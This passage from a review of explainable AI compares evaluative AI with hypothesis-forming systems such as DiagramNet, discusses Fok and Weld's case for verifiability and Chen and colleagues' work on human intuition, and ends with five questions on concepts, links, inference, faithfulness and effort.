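Like Miller, Lim and colleagues start from Peirce's account of abduction, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They want the system to form and test the hypotheses, as DiagramNet does, so that the user "simply acknowledges" the result. In Miller's view, such a user is unlikely to catch a wrong result.

Lim and colleagues have good evidence that building hypotheses into the system made it more accurate, but their evidence about users is much weaker. Seven medical students worked through 40 cases. They trusted the AI in 12 of 14 cases with murmur diagrams, compared with 5 of 13 with heat maps on spectrograms and 8 of 13 with heat maps over time. The researchers used only cases that the AI got right, so the study could not detect over-reliance. As they acknowledge, they also didn't compare the AI's hypotheses with the user's own.

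The house-price study supports Miller's view by showing directly that people follow fewer wrong answers when they can see the evidence for every option. But its participants, like those in Benk and Miller's study, were members of the public, while the case for leaving hypotheses to the user rests on experts' intuitions. A user without expertise may have no good hypothesis to ask about. Miller proposes that the system suggest a shortlist, but then the machine does part of the work of coming up with hypotheses.

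The two designs could be combined. DiagramNet could let a clinician enter her own diagnosis and see how well that disease's murmur shape fits the recording before it shows its own diagnosis. The remaining disagreement would be about whether and when the system should give its own diagnosis.

### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) doubt that any explanation format is enough by itself. They want the person and the AI together to outperform either alone. For that, the person has to accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, so she needs a way to tell them apart that takes less effort than solving the problem herself. An explanation therefore helps only as far as it lets her verify the answer.

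Their model case is a maze. If an AI highlights a path through it, anyone can check that the path crosses no walls. Even a poor AI is useful when its answers can be checked this easily. Suppose the AI is right 10% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 80%. She accepts its answer when it checks out and otherwise solves the problem herself, so together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

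Most explanations describe how a model reached its answer, and most of the tasks that researchers study have no equivalent of tracing the path. No display of feature weights can verify that a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | in all 5 |
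| No | 24 | in 3, but it also did so with only the AI's answer and confidence |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the studies' results. The verifiable tasks, such as mazes and trivia questions, also differ from loan decisions and diagnoses in ways other than verifiability. Requiring the person and the AI together to beat either one alone is a demanding standard, since an explanation can improve someone's decisions without meeting it.

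An explanation can let people check part of the reasoning even if nobody can check the conclusion. The loan officer can't verify today that the applicant will repay, but he can verify the debt figure, which still includes a car loan she has cleared. If her debt is actually low, its weight changes from −2 to +2, and her odds of repaying rise from 4:1 to 64:1. Fok and Weld leave room for this, because they treat verification as a matter of degree. They are more sceptical that people can spot a model's errors by looking for bad reasons, since models often make mistakes for plausible reasons and an answer can be right even when its explanation is wrong.

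Verification uses concepts, links and correct inference. To check the maze, a person has to recognise walls and openings, see how each step connects to the next, and infer that the exit is reachable. Verification also requires the links to end in facts that the user can check for herself. The lender's printed rule lets an applicant predict every decision but doesn't show that refusing her is sensible. Conversely, the highlighted path lets a person verify the answer to this maze but doesn't show how the AI will do on the next one. Fok and Weld accordingly consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, since a path's validity doesn't depend on how the AI found it.

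They also suggest a variation that favours evaluative AI, in which the question is which of three exits is nearest. Answering it requires the shortest paths to all three exits, because the shortest path to the recommended exit proves little by itself.

### What the user has to know already

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation's value also depends on what its user knows about the task. It distinguishes three things a person might understand: the true answer f(x), the model's answer g(x), and the model's error, meaning whether the two differ.

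Chen and colleagues assume that software computes the explanation from the model alone, as it does for SHAP values and counterfactuals. Such an explanation can help someone predict the model's answer, g(x). But it contains no information about the true answer that isn't already in the model, and they assume that the model's answer is the best it can produce. A person with no knowledge of the task therefore can't use the explanation to find the model's errors, and the best policy is to accept every answer. The person and the AI together can outperform the AI alone only if the person brings some knowledge, which Chen and colleagues call intuition.

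They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and sees that a model highlighted "basketball" when it labelled an article as sport. The alien can learn that the model associates the string with the label, but not whether it should. A human reader can judge whether the highlighted feature is relevant and whether it should count for or against the label. For example, someone who sees that a model used race to predict reoffending has a reason to doubt the prediction.

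In their experiment, 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, based on age, education, a simulated model's answer and a highlighted feature. The 106 people who saw the features renamed "A" and "B" agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names. Without recognisable concepts, people had little basis for disagreeing.

The explanation affected people's agreement with the model less than whether its answer matched their beliefs. Seventy people believed beforehand that education matters more to income than age does, and that income rises with both. When the model's answer matched what those beliefs implied, they agreed 91% of the time if it highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. When the answer contradicted their beliefs, they agreed at most 25% of the time, whichever feature it highlighted. The study measured agreement,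 not accuracy, and Chen and colleagues say it doesn't test their theorems directly.

"Intuition" arguably covers nearly everything a person might know, including how to read, so real users almost always have some. If so, the theorem rules out little in practice, though it gives designers a reason to specify what knowledge an explanation relies on. Explanations can also include information from outside the model, such as a quotation from a trusted source or, as Chen and colleagues themselves suggest, how often the model has been right in similar cases.

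Evidence for several hypotheses can give limited help even to a user with no knowledge of the task. If two house prices have almost equal support, she can infer that the classifier's answer was a close call and be less confident in it. She would still do best to choose the price with more support, because she has no other basis for choosing.

### The five questions

1. **Concepts.** The hypotheses are the user's own or come from a shortlist she recognises. The findings are usually the model's input features. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, extended the method to skin images, where the evidence can be a named concept such as "regular pigmentation" or a numbered pattern that the user has to interpret. They tested the models' accuracy but not whether the evidence helped anyone.

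2. **Links.** Each finding has a link to each hypothesis, with a direction and a strength. Weight of evidence doesn't show links among findings or among hypotheses. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose argument graphs that would add them, so that a fever could support a diagnosis and the diagnosis could support a treatment. They have not yet tested the idea on users.

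3. **Inference.** The user can compare hypotheses and work out how the balance would change if a finding were wrong. She will go astray if she ignores the starting odds or if the weights count overlapping findings twice.

4. **Faithfulness.** The weights are faithful to a classifier that decides by adding them up, as the one in the house-price study did. They can still mislead people about the world, as they did with the expensive house.

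5. **Effort.** Considering several hypotheses is more work than reading one answer. It took no extra time with house prices but over half as long again with word puzzles, compared with a bare recommendation. That may be worthwhile for a disputed loan or a difficult diagnosis, but probably not for hundreds of routine decisions a day.
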